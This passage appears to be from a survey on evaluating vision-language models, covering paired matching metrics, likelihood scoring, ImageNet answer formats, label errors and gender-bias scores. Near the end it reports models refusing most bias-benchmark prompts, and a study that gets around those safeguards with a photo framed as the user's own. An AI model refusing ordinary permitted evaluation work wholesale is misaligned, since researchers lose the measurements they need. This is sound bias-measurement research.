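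Their chance levels also differ. Chance is 6.25% for one round of four guesses, though the exact figure depends on how the evaluator combines the two orders. Gemini's 12.0% may therefore be better than guessing, while SigLIP-2's higher score of 13.9% is worse than random scores would get.

### Likelihoods across images and lengths

Qwen2-VL passes 36.5% of the items when it chooses captions, where chance is 25%, but 0.5% (one item in 200) when it chooses images. Both scores are calculated from the same four likelihoods for each item.

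A generative model spreads a total probability of 1 over everything it might write about an image. How much of that falls on a short phrase about a tin depends on the tin, but also on what else the picture invites the model to mention. An edit can change this and so raise or lower the likelihood of both captions together. In an invented example, one photograph shows a red tin and the other a blue one, with these mean log-likelihoods:

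| | "a red metal tin" | "a blue metal tin" |
|---|---|---|
| Red tin | −2.0 | −2.3 |
| Blue tin | −1.6 | −1.5 |

Along the rows, the model picks the right caption for each photograph, so the item passes the text score. Down the columns, it picks the photograph of the blue tin for both captions, because both score higher with it, so the item fails the image score. Delisle and Perona attribute the low image scores to this kind of variation between photographs.

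The problem is worse on some benchmarks than on others. In their 2023 work on VisualGPTScore, Lin and colleagues point out that ranking images by the likelihood of a caption is in theory the best rule if the images are equally probable beforehand. This rule worked fairly well on Winoground. BLIP's image score was 21.5% by caption likelihood and 15.8% by the match head, and LLaVA-1.5 did about as well at choosing images (37.0%) as at choosing captions (36.3%). This is probably because Winoground's photographs differ in many ways, so the right one can raise a caption's likelihood a lot. CompoSET's images differ by a single edit, and a small offset between the images can hide that edit's effect on the likelihood.

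Length causes a similar problem when a model chooses between captions. BLIP-2 gained about 11 points on SugarCrepe when its scores were not divided by caption length, and the way SugarCrepe makes its false captions suggests why. Some replace or swap words, but others add an object or an attribute to the true caption, which makes the false one longer. Suppose the true caption has ten tokens with an average log-likelihood of −2.0, and the false one adds two easily predicted tokens at −1.0 each. The sums are −20 and −22, so the true caption scores higher. The averages are −2.0 and about −1.8, so the false one scores higher. The sum gives the right answer here because it favours shorter text, without any help from the image. The average is biased too, because adding predictable words raises it.

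### Captions that give the answer away

Even with captions of equal length, a likelihood score rewards a model for assigning a higher probability to the more natural sentence. In one test from the ARO benchmark, a model is given a photograph from the captioned collection Flickr30k and must tell the intact caption from four scrambled ones. BLIP barely needed the photographs to do this. Lin and colleagues gave the same test to OPT, a language model that takes no images, and it found the intact caption 98.6% of the time. CLIP, which did receive the photographs, found it 60% of the time, so ranking the two by accuracy would put OPT first.

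SugarCrepe used a language model to write fluent false captions, so that text alone would not reveal the answer. This greatly reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Three text-only language models scored between 41% and 67% on its three kinds of item, where guessing gives 50%. When Lin and colleagues gave BLIP random noise in place of the photographs, it still chose the right caption for 77.1% of the items with swapped words, compared with 63.3% for CLIP with the actual photographs.

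A sensible baseline for a likelihood score is therefore the same model's score without the image. On the swapped items, BLIP scores 91.0% with the photographs, 28 points more than CLIP, and 77.1% without them. The photographs add 14 points to BLIP's score, and CLIP is 13 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Subtraction is a crude way to compare the two, since gains are harder to make near 100%, but most of BLIP's lead seems to come from its knowledge of English. Lin and colleagues also try to remove this knowledge from the score, which is a form of calibration.

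The preference for natural sentences can also lower a model's accuracy. In *An Examination of the Compositionality of Large Generative Vision-Language Models*, Ma, Li and Liang (2023) had LLaVA-7B choose among three texts by likelihood for each of 507 photographs from Flickr30k. When the choices were the true caption and two scrambled versions of it, LLaVA chose correctly 98.62% of the time. In another test, they replaced the true caption with a bare list of what the photograph showed, such as "elderly asian woman, straw-like hat, bicycle, gray car", and the other two texts were fluent captions of unrelated pictures. LLaVA picked the list only 27.02% of the time, less than the third expected from guessing. In the paper's example, a caption about giraffes eating grass scored higher than both the list and the full true caption.

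CLIP showed the opposite pattern, easily rejecting unrelated captions but struggling with scrambled ones. Which of the two models scores higher therefore depends on the kind of wrong answers the benchmark uses. According to Ma and colleagues, CLIP's well-known insensitivity to word order comes partly from the scoring function. When they scored LLaVA by text similarity instead of likelihood, scrambling the captions also affected its scores much less.

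Winoground's paired metrics prevent a model from scoring well by ignoring the images and choosing the caption that reads better. Such a model chooses the same caption for both photographs, so it gets one of the two choices wrong and fails the item.

The scoring function still matters after the shortcut is blocked. LLaVA-1.5 has a group score of 24.8% when scored by caption likelihood and 29.8% when scored by the probability of "yes". In the 2024 study, Lin and colleagues also tried three methods that break a caption into smaller questions and combine the model's answers. With these methods, LLaVA-1.5 scored 15.5%, 15.5% and 10.0%. Changing only the scoring method can therefore move the model's score from below the pointwise chance level of 16.7% to well above it.

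### Scoring the pairing as a whole

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score hides abilities that models have. Their alternative, GroupMatch, asks only whether the right pairing as a whole beats the wrong one:

$$r_0+r_1>w_0+w_1$$

The tins pass this test because the right pairing scores −3.5 and the wrong one scores −3.9. If one photograph raises the scores of both captions by the same amount, that amount cancels, and so does a constant preference for one caption. With two pairings, the chance level is 1/2. With three images and three captions, it is 1/6, while the chance level of the group score drops to 1/60.

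On Winoground the change of metric has a large effect:

| Model | Scoring function | Group score | GroupMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B16 | similarity of embeddings | 7.25% | 60.00% |
| SigLIP-B16 | similarity of embeddings | 10.25% | 67.00% |
| SmolVLM-256M | probability of "yes" | 7.25% | 61.75% |
| GPT-4.1 | probability of "yes" | 69.75% | 91.38% |

Switching from group score to GroupMatch shrinks GPT-4.1's lead over SigLIP from 59.5 points to 24.4, even though the four scores per item are the same. Much of SigLIP's rise, but not all of it, reflects the higher chance level. Under the assumptions of the sensitivity table, GroupMatch accuracy is $\Phi(d')$, so SigLIP's 67% corresponds to $d'=0.44$. A model with that sensitivity and independent errors should have a group score of about 28%. SigLIP's is far lower, at 10.25%, which suggests that constant preferences for one image or caption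 made it fail many items that it could otherwise have solved.

A weakness of GroupMatch is that its result can change with the scale of the scores, because it adds the four numbers up, while the group score uses only their order. Suppose a model gives the right pairs "yes" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60 and the wrong pairs 0.90 and 0.70. The right pairing sums to 1.59 and the wrong one to 1.60, so the item fails. In log-odds, the same probabilities sum to about 5.0 for the right pairing and 3.0 for the wrong one, so the item passes. GroupMatch also needs numerical scores, and Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 because GPT-5 did not provide log probabilities at the time.

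Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's 91.38% as the first Winoground result above human performance, which they take to be 85.5%. The human figure is a group score. Every item that passes the group score also passes GroupMatch, so the crowd workers who set it would get at least 85.5% on the new metric, and probably more. The paper anticipates this objection by arguing that training the model on the pairings it has chosen can turn a high GroupMatch score into an equally high group score. But the crowd workers received no such training, and nobody told them that the four pairs belonged together.

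That last piece of information can raise accuracy substantially. When Zhu and colleagues removed the grouping and had SigLIP match all of Winoground's images and captions at once, its accuracy fell from 67% to 44.38%. On MMVP-VLM, a benchmark of image pairs that CLIP tends to confuse, it fell from 81.48% to 39.63%. A search engine that receives a single query has no second caption to rule out, so the lower figures may better reflect how such a model would do in practice.

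Zhu and colleagues' full method, test-time matching, also trains the model on the test set, without using the correct answers. The model pairs the images and captions in every group, and the method keeps the pairings with the largest margins, at first about 15% to 30% of the groups. It then fine-tunes the model on these pairings, lowers the margin threshold and repeats until it covers nearly all the groups. On MMVP-VLM, this raises SigLIP's score to 89.44%, just above GPT-4.1's 88.52%. Zhu and colleagues report that SigLIP surpasses GPT-4.1, but only SigLIP had trained on the test images.

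## How much of the gap comes from the answer format

On ImageNet, a dual encoder normally picks from all 1,000 class names. A generative model can do the same, choose from a few options, or name the object in its own words. The studies that disagree about how the two types compare used different answer formats.

### The dispute in 2024

In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) compared ten generative models with two dual encoders. With all the class names in the prompt, GPT-4 classified 60.6% of the ImageNet photographs correctly. CLIP got 74.8% right, and EVA-CLIP, a larger encoder of the same kind, got 79.2%. Most of the open models couldn't fit all 1,000 names into their prompts. When these models named the object without a list, the best scored 32.3%.

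An answer counted as correct only if it contained the class name word for word, which penalized models on datasets with very specific names. On Stanford Cars, which has 196 types of car, the open model LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.0%. When Zhang's team instead used the class name with the highest likelihood as the model's answer, it scored 18.2%. After a correction for how likely each name was without the photograph, it scored 48.8%, compared with 77.5% for CLIP. On ImageNet, the same two steps raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 22.8% to 35.3% and then to 47.6%. That is still 27 points below CLIP's score, even though LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP to process its images.

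Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to training data. A simple classifier trained on LLaVA-1.5's internal vectors reached 77.1% on ImageNet, so the vectors contained most of the information needed to classify the images, but the model often failed to produce the right name. After training on ImageNet's photographs and class names, LLaVA-1.5 scored 85.7%, about the same as a CLIP-based classifier trained on the same data (85.2%).

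Later that year, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) reported in *Revisiting MLLMs* that newer generative models had caught up with the encoders. For each photograph, the generative models chose from 26 options lettered A to Z, made up of the correct class and 25 wrong ones drawn at random. The encoders compared the photograph with the same 26 names. On ImageNet, the generative model Qwen2-VL scored 97.4% and the encoder SigLIP scored 97.7%. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) had CLIP and the generative model LLaVA choose among four classes for computer-generated pictures, and LLaVA did better on the ambiguous ones.

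The models had improved since the first study, but the task had also become much easier. A set of 25 random classes rarely includes a breed similar to the dog in the photograph, and two models that both score over 97% must be within 3 points of each other. Fewer options shrink a gap even if neither model changes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, LLaVA-1.5 trailed CLIP by 46 points with 100 candidate classes and by 6 points with two. The signal detection model from the previous section predicts a gap of about 4 points with two classes if both models keep the sensitivity they showed with 100.

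The easier format doesn't explain the whole change, though. LLaVA-1.5 also had 26 options and scored 76.3%, compared with 96.3% for CLIP. Qwen2-VL scored 21 points higher than LLaVA-1.5 in the same format, so that difference must come from the models.

### Four options

Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o and four open generative models on the same photographs in several formats. For comparison, they included supervised classifiers and encoders such as SigLIP 2. The supervised classifiers learn from ImageNet's labelled photographs and can output only its classes.

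One format offered four options. In the easy version, the three wrong options, or distractors, were random classes. In the hard version, they were classes that EVA-02, a supervised classifier, often confuses with the right one. Four of the generative models answered both versions for 625 photographs, one per class, and also chose from the full list:

| Model | Four options, random | Four options, confusable | All 1,000 classes |
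|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 90.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6% | 83.7% | 63.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3% | 79.9% | 42.6% |

The four models score within 0.4 points of each other with random distractors but 32 points apart with the full list. If a benchmark used only random distractors, all four would appear to have solved ImageNet.

Scores also depend on how researchers choose difficult distractors. Liu and colleagues had used class names with similar meanings and found that Qwen2-VL lost only 2.3 points. But things with similar names don't always look alike. For "lens cap", this method picks "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap". GPT-4o scored 95.9% with distractors chosen this way, about halfway between its scores with random classes and with EVA-02's confusions.

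A short list of options can also lead a model to choose a wrong label that is scored as correct. When Kisel and colleagues had people relabel the 625 photographs, 88 of the original labels turned out to be wrong. GPT-4o still chose the original label for almost all of these, presumably because the three random classes were even further off. Part of its 99.6% score therefore comes from ruling out absurd options.

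GPT-4o's 90.7% on the four-option test can't be compared with SigLIP 2's 84.1% on the full list, because the encoders weren't tested with four options. Giving SigLIP 2 the same confusable options might not make the comparison fair either. Those options come from a supervised classifier's mistakes, which are more like the encoders' mistakes than the generative models', so they could be harder for the encoders.

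### The full list and open answers

For the main comparison, Kisel and colleagues used 31,250 photographs from 625 classes. They scored the full-list answers both with and without mapping stray answers to the nearest class name. In the open format, the model saw no list. These are the results with ImageNet's original labels:

| Model | Full list, exact names only | Full list, with mapping | Open answer, with mapping |
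|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |

The fifth model, PaliGemma 2, couldn't take the full list and scored 37.1% with open answers. The larger SigLIP 2 scored 84.1%.

LLaVA-OneVision trails SigLIP 2 by 41 points in the first column and by 22 in the last, so nearly half of the larger gap depends on the format. GPT-4o's gap to SigLIP 2 instead widens with the open format, from 8 points to 13. InternVL3.5 leads LLaVA-OneVision by 21 points if only exact names count and by 12 with mapping, but trails it by 3 with open answers. This reversal holds with all three text encoders that Kisel's team tried for the mapping, with LLaVA-OneVision ahead by 3 to 4 points. The lead of GPT-4o, a proprietary model, over Qwen3-VL, an open model, falls from 12 points to 2.

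The study's headline table reports each generative model's score on its better task, which puts InternVL3.5 (64.3%) about 2 points ahead of LLaVA-OneVision (62.0%). That lead does not appear when both models are scored in the same format.

### Answers outside the list

Despite instructions to use only names from the list, InternVL3.5 gave answers that were not on it for 0.9% of the photographs, GPT-4o for 5.3%, Qwen3-VL for 10.5% and LLaVA-OneVision for 26.8%. Some of these answers are reasonable. GPT-4o wrote "seagull" for a photograph of a bird by the sea, but ImageNet has no seagull class. The original label was "breakwater", and the people who relabelled the photograph chose "albatross" and "mountain". Qwen3-VL wrote "Brooklyn bridge" where the label was "suspension bridge".

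Mapping assigns only a minority of these answers to a correct class. Kisel and colleagues report shares of 44% for LLaVA-OneVision, 39% for Qwen3-VL, 34% for GPT-4o and 31% for InternVL3.5. But these figures include photographs that show no ImageNet class, for which the study counts any answer as correct. Without those photographs, the shares are about 40%, 32%, 23% and 21%. Mapping raises LLaVA-OneVision's score by 9 points and InternVL3.5's by 0.2, mainly because LLaVA-OneVision gives answers that need mapping much more often.

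In the open format, every answer must be mapped to a class name, and the mapping method can change a score as much as switching models can. Qwen3-VL's score ranges from 57.7% to 68.7% depending on which text encoder is used and whether it embeds the class name alone or averages the embeddings of several phrases containing the name. Kisel's team chose the text encoder for each model by accuracy on the same photographs used for scoring, which probably makes the open-format scores slightly too high.

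Asking for a class number instead of a name nearly eliminates answers outside the list, but it also makes all four models less accurate. On the 625-photograph sample, GPT-4o dropped from 74.2% to 70.2%, Qwen3-VL from 64.2% to 48.0%, and LLaVA-OneVision from 42.6% to 7.7%. To answer with a number, a model must also find the right one in a list of 1,000, which an encoder never has to do.

### Several photographs in one request

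A list of 1,000 names makes a long prompt, so researchers often save money by sending several photographs with it. An encoder processes each photograph separately, but a generative model's answer about one photograph can be influenced by the others in the request. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 42.6% with one photograph per request to 27.2% with ten, while the accuracy of GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL hardly changed.

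The order of the photographs can have an even larger effect. When every photograph in a batch came from the same class, GPT-4o scored 86.0%, compared with 75.8% for random batches, because it tended to repeat one label for the whole batch. Qwen3-VL gained 13 points in the same way. An evaluator who worked through ImageNet class by class could therefore conclude that GPT-4o beats SigLIP 2. Kisel and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the photographs, and they gave LLaVA-OneVision one photograph at a time.

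Batch size may also explain why OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored only 55.9% on ImageNet in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025), while the older GPT-4o scored 77.2%. Both models received 100 photographs at a time. In a separate test, o4-mini did much better with smaller batches, whereas the reasoning models o1 and o3 did better with larger ones.

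### Errors in the labels

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if it shows several things. Annotators working with Kisel and colleagues listed every ImageNet class they could see. They found more than one in 38% of the photographs and none in 4%. In another 10%, they found at least one class, but not the one in the original label.

With the new labels, an answer is correct if it matches any class on the photograph's list. The generative models gained the most, between 6.0 points (GPT-4o) and 10.8 points (PaliGemma 2). The larger SigLIP 2 gained 3.0, and EVA-02 lost 0.1. GPT-4o now trails SigLIP 2 by 4.8 points instead of 7.7, and EVA-02 by 7.7 instead of 13.7. Any answer also counts as correct for a photograph with no valid class, which can add up to 4.3 points to a model's score, so the gains don't come only from better labels.

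Supervised classifiers gain little, probably because they were trained on labels with similar errors and so often reproduce the test's labeling mistakes. The effect is clearest on the 1,894 photographs that show exactly one ImageNet class but were originally labeled as another. InternVL3.5 got 39.0% of these right, GPT-4o 38.3%, SigLIP 2 33.9% and EVA-02 26.8%, which is nearly the reverse of their order on the full set.

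The new labels may also be biased, because the annotators saw 20 suggestions from a model for each photograph. In a second round, annotators reviewed the most difficult photographs alongside both sets of labels and anonymous answers from GPT-4o and SigLIP 2. Where GPT-4o had disagreed with the new label, they adopted its answer or added it to the labels about half the time. Kisel and colleagues see this as evidence that errors remained after the first round, though people may also accept a plausible suggestion too easily. The main results use the labels from the first round.

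The relabelled set also leaves out most wild animals, because only experts can tell many of them apart. This omission may make the generative models look more accurate than they are. In the 26-option test by Liu and colleagues, SigLIP identified 93.7% of birds and Qwen2-VL 79.5%, although the two were level on ImageNet as a whole.

### The case for a common format

These results strengthen the case for a common protocol. Some of the gap that researchers had attributed to the models came from strict name matching and wrong labels, and fixing both narrows the gap between the two types of model. The encoders' lead over GPT-4o is also fairly stable when both choose from the full list. Ramachandran and colleagues measured 84.4% for an open version of CLIP and 77.2% for GPT-4o. This 7-point difference is close to the 8 points that Kisel's team found with different encoders and prompts.

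But the choice of common format still favours some models. The full class list suits GPT-4o and InternVL3.5, while open answers suit LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL. Open answers are an unnatural task for a dual encoder, which needs candidate texts to choose from. In *On Large Multimodal Models as Open World Image Classifiers* (Conti, 2025), generative models beat encoders that had to find their answers in large text collections, but they did not beat a CLIP model that had the class list.

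Another approach is to put the specialist through the same procedure as the generative model. Ramachandran and colleagues did this for object detection, where a model has to draw a box around each object. GPT-4o scored only 5.1 out of 100 when it gave coordinates directly, so they cut the image into a grid, asked GPT-4o which cells contained the object, and zoomed in until only the object was left. GPT-4o scored 31.9 this way, and the specialist model Co-DETR scored 80.2 with its own boxes. When they passed Co-DETR's boxes through the same grid, its score dropped to 51.5, so 29 points of the 48-point gap came from the procedure. The grid helped GPT-4o but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 31.3 with direct coordinates to 18.1.

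Examples in the prompt can narrow the gap too. In *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers*, Garosi, Farina and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2-VL and CLIP on ten datasets other than ImageNet. Without examples, Qwen2-VL averaged 61.3% and CLIP 72.9%. With examples, Qwen2-VL averaged 79.0% and CLIP 79.8%. But the two models received different help. CLIP had 16 labelled photographs of every class, while Qwen2-VL had 16 in total, which a smaller CLIP model had picked for their similarity to the test photograph. Choosing the most common label among those 16 scored only 64.8%, so Qwen2-VL was doing more than copying that label. Still, its 79.0% reflects both Qwen2-VL and the CLIP encoder that picked its examples.

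None of these tests includes the current proprietary models. Kisel and colleagues left out GPT-5 because of problems with its interface. The newest OpenAI models that Ramachandran and colleagues tested are o3 and o4-mini. With the full list on 1,000 photographs, o3 scored 78.0%, compared with 76.7% for GPT-4o. The encoders' lead on ImageNet was therefore measured against models from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, which SAGE includes, may have closed the gap.

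## Whether a bias score keeps its size across model types

Accuracy is the share of items a model answers correctly, whatever its type. Bias scores come in several units, and evaluators can compute some scores only for certain types of model. Even a bias score in a familiar unit, such as the difference between two accuracies, can grow or shrink with a model's general ability at the task.

### Five kinds of bias score

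An *accuracy gap* is accuracy on one group minus accuracy on another. A model that recognises 90% of male doctors as doctors and 80% of female ones has a gap of 10 percentage points. An evaluator can measure this gap in all three types of model, as long as their answers can be checked.

A *rate of stereotyped choices* needs no right answers. It measures how often a model picks the answer that fits a stereotype, or how much more often it gives an answer for one group than for another. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, ask generative models questions such as "Is this person selfish?" about photographs of men and women, with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unsure". Their score is

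$$\text{YGap}=P(\text{Yes}\mid\text{men})-P(\text{Yes}\mid\text{women})$$

They score CLIP by *retrieval skew* instead. The evaluator searches a gender-balanced set of photographs for a neutral text, such as "A photo of a doctor", and counts how many of the top $k$ results show each gender. If $\phi_g$ is the share of gender $g$, then

$$\text{MaxSkew@}k=\max_g\,\ln\frac{\phi_g}{1/2}$$

An even split gives 0, and a split of 70 to 30 gives 0.34.

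The *embedding-association effect size* uses the vectors directly. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, applied it to 131 CLIP models. For each picture or word $w$, let $s(w)$ be its average cosine with a set of pleasant words or pictures minus its average cosine with a set of unpleasant ones. For two groups $X$ and $Y$, the effect size is

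$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y)}{\text{SD}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the unit, so a rescaled cosine gives the same $d$. But this also means $d$ doesn't show how large the difference is in cosine. If two groups are the same size and every picture in one scores exactly 0.001 higher than every picture in the other, $d$ is 2, its maximum, even though a difference that small would rarely change a search result.

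A *distance between answer distributions* compares everything a model produces for each group, for example the jobs it gives to characters in stories. A common choice is the total variation distance between two sets of proportions $p$ and $q$:

$$\text{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_k|p_k-q_k|$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

| Bias score | Dual encoder | Open generative | Proprietary |
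|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | yes | yes | yes, if the model answers |
| Rate of stereotyped choices | only by comparing candidate captions | yes | yes, if the model answers |
| Embedding-association effect size | yes | only from internal vectors | no, if the interface returns only text |
| Retrieval skew | yes | possible by scoring each picture alone | possible with written ratings, but with many ties |
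| Distance between answer distributions | no free text to compare | yes | yes |

Papers that cover two types of model therefore often report two scores. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) finds features inside a model that respond to one social group and switches them off. It reports a 9–16% reduction in MaxSkew for CLIP and a 40–50% decrease in "gender disproportion" for the generative model InternVL2. These ranges are not comparable, so they don't show that the method works far better on InternVL2. The CLIP range matches the average drop in points on a MaxSkew scale multiplied by 100. As a share of CLIP's original score, the drop is 33% to 59%. Gender disproportion is also a different kind of quantity, the rate at which "yes" answers differ significantly between pictures of men and women. It depends on the number of pictures,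 because a larger sample makes smaller differences significant.

A percentage change in a bias score can mislead when the starting score is close to zero. Hirota and colleagues made small changes to the photographs in gender benchmarks, such as blurring the background or blacking out a tenth of the objects, and measured the bias again. The scores changed by up to 175% for generative models, which were scored with YGap, and up to 43% for CLIP models, which were scored with MaxSkew. YGap can be close to zero, and the study excluded only starting values below half a percentage point, so a one-point change from a YGap of 0.6 points would count as 167%. MaxSkew takes the larger of two skews and is rarely that close to zero. The difference between 175% and 43% is therefore not evidence that the generative models are less stable.

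### VisoGender's comparison of encoders and captioning models

*VISOGENDER* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure gender bias in two types of model with the same score. It uses 690 photographs of people in 23 occupations. A third of the photographs show one person with an object, and the model has to choose between captions such as "the doctor and his stethoscope" and "the doctor and her stethoscope". The others show two people, such as a doctor and a patient, and the pronoun refers to the doctor. Annotators labelled each person's perceived gender, and every occupation has equal numbers of masculine and feminine subjects.

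For the six encoders, Hall's team embedded both complete captions and chose the one more similar to the photograph. For the two captioning models, BLIP-2 and GIT, they instead supplied the photograph and the start of a caption, such as "An image of a doctor and", and compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word. The accuracies are averaged over the two genders, and the accuracy gaps are in points. A negative gap means the model was more accurate on women.

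| Model | One person | Two people, same gender | Two people, different genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92%, gap −14 | 79%, gap −18 | 36%, gap −35 |
| OpenCLIP-2B | 96%, gap −7 | 77%, gap −42 | 44%, gap −32 |
| OpenCLIP-400M | 84%, gap −27 | 80%, gap −26 | 46%, gap −33 |
| SLIP | 77%, gap +14 | 51%, gap +12 | 34%, gap +17 |
| DeCLIP | 87%, gap +6 | 74%, gap −14 | 29%, gap −19 |
| FILIP | 41%, gap +6 | 49%, gap +36 | 50%, gap +37 |
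| BLIP-2 (captioning) | 92%, gap −9 | 93%, gap +6 | 60%, gap +9 |
| GIT (captioning) | 96%, gap −7 | 97%, gap −7 | 48%, gap −47 |

Only the middle column supports Hall and colleagues' conclusion that captioning models are generally less biased than encoders. The gaps in that column are 6 and 7 points for the captioning models and 12 to 42 for the encoders. With one person in the picture, GIT ties with OpenCLIP-2B on both accuracy and gap, and two encoders, DeCLIP and FILIP, have the smallest gaps. FILIP's small gap is weak evidence of fairness, though, because its accuracy is worse than chance. When the two people differ in gender, BLIP-2 has the smallest gap and GIT the largest of all eight models, and the average size of the gap is 28 points for the captioning models and 29 for the encoders.

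So the conclusion depends heavily on BLIP-2 and on the pictures with two people of the same gender. It also rests on a comparison between two different scoring functions. Hall's team attribute the captioning models' better results to how the pronoun is read off. An encoder has to compress a whole caption into one vector, and the two captions differ in a single word, whereas a captioning model produces its probabilities for the pronoun before the word "patient" has appeared. BLIP-2 could have served as a control, because it can also score pictures and captions by similarity, but the results table has only its next-word score.

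The answer options matter as well. When Hall's team added "their", which is always grammatical, CLIP chose it over "his" and "her" for 17% of the pictures and BLIP-2 for 1%. The new option therefore hardly changed BLIP-2's task but left fewer CLIP answers for comparing "his" with "her". In pictures of one person, CLIP also chose "their" 12 percentage points more often for men than for women.

CLIP is more accurate on women in VisoGender's first test, but in the second, where the search text is neutral, such as "the doctor and their patient", it ranks men higher. The share of men in its top ten results exceeds the share of women by 16 points on average. Random rankings average zero with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so this gap is unlikely to be luck. CLIP's MaxSkew for the top five results is no evidence of bias, because a bias score, like accuracy, can have a chance level above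 zero. Five results can't split evenly between men and women, so MaxSkew@5 can't be lower than 0.18. Random rankings average 0.28, and CLIP scores 0.27.

### A fixed lean at different accuracies

The accuracy gap mixes a model's leaning towards one pronoun with its ability to identify which pronoun is right. It therefore may not be a fair way to compare bias across models, even though it is measured in the same points for all of them.

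Suppose the evidence for the right pronoun is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1, and the model adds a constant $b$ towards "his" whatever the picture shows. It is right about a man if the evidence plus $b$ is positive, and right about a woman if the evidence minus $b$ is positive. The gap is then

$$\Delta=\Phi(\mu+b)-\Phi(\mu-b)$$

With the lean fixed at $b=0.3$, only the model's ability changes in this table:

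| Mean evidence $\mu$ | Accuracy on men | Accuracy on women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70.9% | 48.0% | 22.9 points |
| 1 | 90.3% | 75.8% | 14.5 points |
| 2 | 98.9% | 95.5% | 3.4 points |

For a small lean, the gap is roughly $2b\,\varphi(\mu)$, where $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve. The lean changes the answer only when the evidence is close to balanced, and a capable model has few such cases. An evaluator who compared the first and last rows might report that the model in the last row is nearly seven times less biased, although both models lean equally towards "his".

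GIT's results fit this pattern well. Its gap is −7 points with one person in the picture and −47 with two people of different genders. A constant lean of 0.6 towards "her" would produce gaps of about −8 and −45 at the accuracies GIT reached, so its lean need not have changed between the two tests. GIT did, however, lose the ability to identify which person the pronoun referred to.

The same calculation can reverse the ranking of two models. On pictures with one person, SLIP has a gap of 14 points and GIT has a gap of 7. But SLIP's accuracy is only 77%, and its results correspond to a lean of about 0.24, roughly half of GIT's. The estimate for GIT is rough because its 7-point gap comes from about nine errors on 115 men and one on 115 women. On pictures with two people of different genders, where errors are common, GIT's estimated lean is also larger, at more than twice SLIP's.

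Accuracy doesn't explain every difference. CLIP and BLIP-2 are both right 92% of the time with one person in the picture, but CLIP has a larger gap, although each gap has a margin of error of about 7 points. With two people of different genders, the estimated lean is about 0.5 for CLIP and 0.1 for BLIP-2. BLIP-2 therefore seems to lean less than CLIP on this test, though the reason could be the model or the next-word scoring. BLIP-2 also leans toward "her" with one person and "his" with two, so correcting for a fixed lean would not suit all of its answers.

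### Refusals and neutral answers

Comparing the probabilities of "his" and "her" always yields an answer, but a generative model that writes its own answer can decline to choose, so the evaluator has to decide how to score a refusal.

If a model answered every question and said "yes" to "Is this person selfish?" for 50% of men and 30% of women, its YGap would be 20 points. If it instead refuses 80% of the questions about each group, and a refusal counts as not saying "yes", the rates fall to 10% and 6% and the gap to 4 points. Dropping the refusals would restore the 20-point gap but leave only a fifth of the data. Unequal refusal rates can also reverse the apparent bias. If the model refuses 80% of the questions about men and 60% of those about women, the rates become 10% for men and 12% for women.

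Vision-language models often refuse to answer bias benchmark prompts. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, sampled 300 prompts from each of four bias benchmarks and checked the answers by hand. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the benchmark, and GPT-5 refused 49% to 97%. Open models also refused, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B did so more often than GPT-5 on two of the four benchmarks, so proprietary models don't always refuse more than open ones.

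Researchers have to choose what counts as a refusal. Hirota and Boone's team included any output that doesn't allow a statistical comparison of groups. One of their four benchmarks, SBBench, asks questions such as who in a picture is more intelligent. An and colleagues also use SBBench, but they treat "cannot be determined" as the right answer to questions that can't be answered from the picture. A cautious model could therefore get full marks in their study but be unusable in Hirota and Boone's.

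Neutral answers cause a milder form of the problem. When Wang and colleagues developed the story task for VLBiasBench, they first asked models to imagine a story based on the picture. Most models only described the picture, which made bias hard to assess. In the final prompt, they tell the model to use the person's racial information and, preferably, to show some emotional tendency. The benchmark therefore measures how models respond to pressure, and a model trained to resist it will get a low bias score. Such safeguards may partly explain GPT-4o's low scores.

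Hirota and Boone's team tried to get around the safeguards by attaching a photograph of a face as if it were the user's own, with a note such as "I've attached my photo", and then asking for something unrelated to it. The model wrote a story about an imaginary person, explained a term such as "linear algebra", or answered multiple-choice exam questions. A language model extracted the characters' jobs and other traits from the stories and judged which explanations were more technical. The score is a total variation distance, scaled from 0 to 100. If a model never adapted its answers to the user's apparent gender or race, the two groups being compared would get the same mix of stories.

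Averaged over gender and race, the four proprietary models scored 19.0 on stories and the 16 open models scored 29.3. None of the models refused, so refusals cannot be the whole reason for the lower scores of proprietary models. But the two types overlap, as GPT-4o's gender score on stories, 26.3, is higher than those of three open models. On explanations, the two types scored almost the same, with 4.5 for proprietary models and 4.7 for open models.

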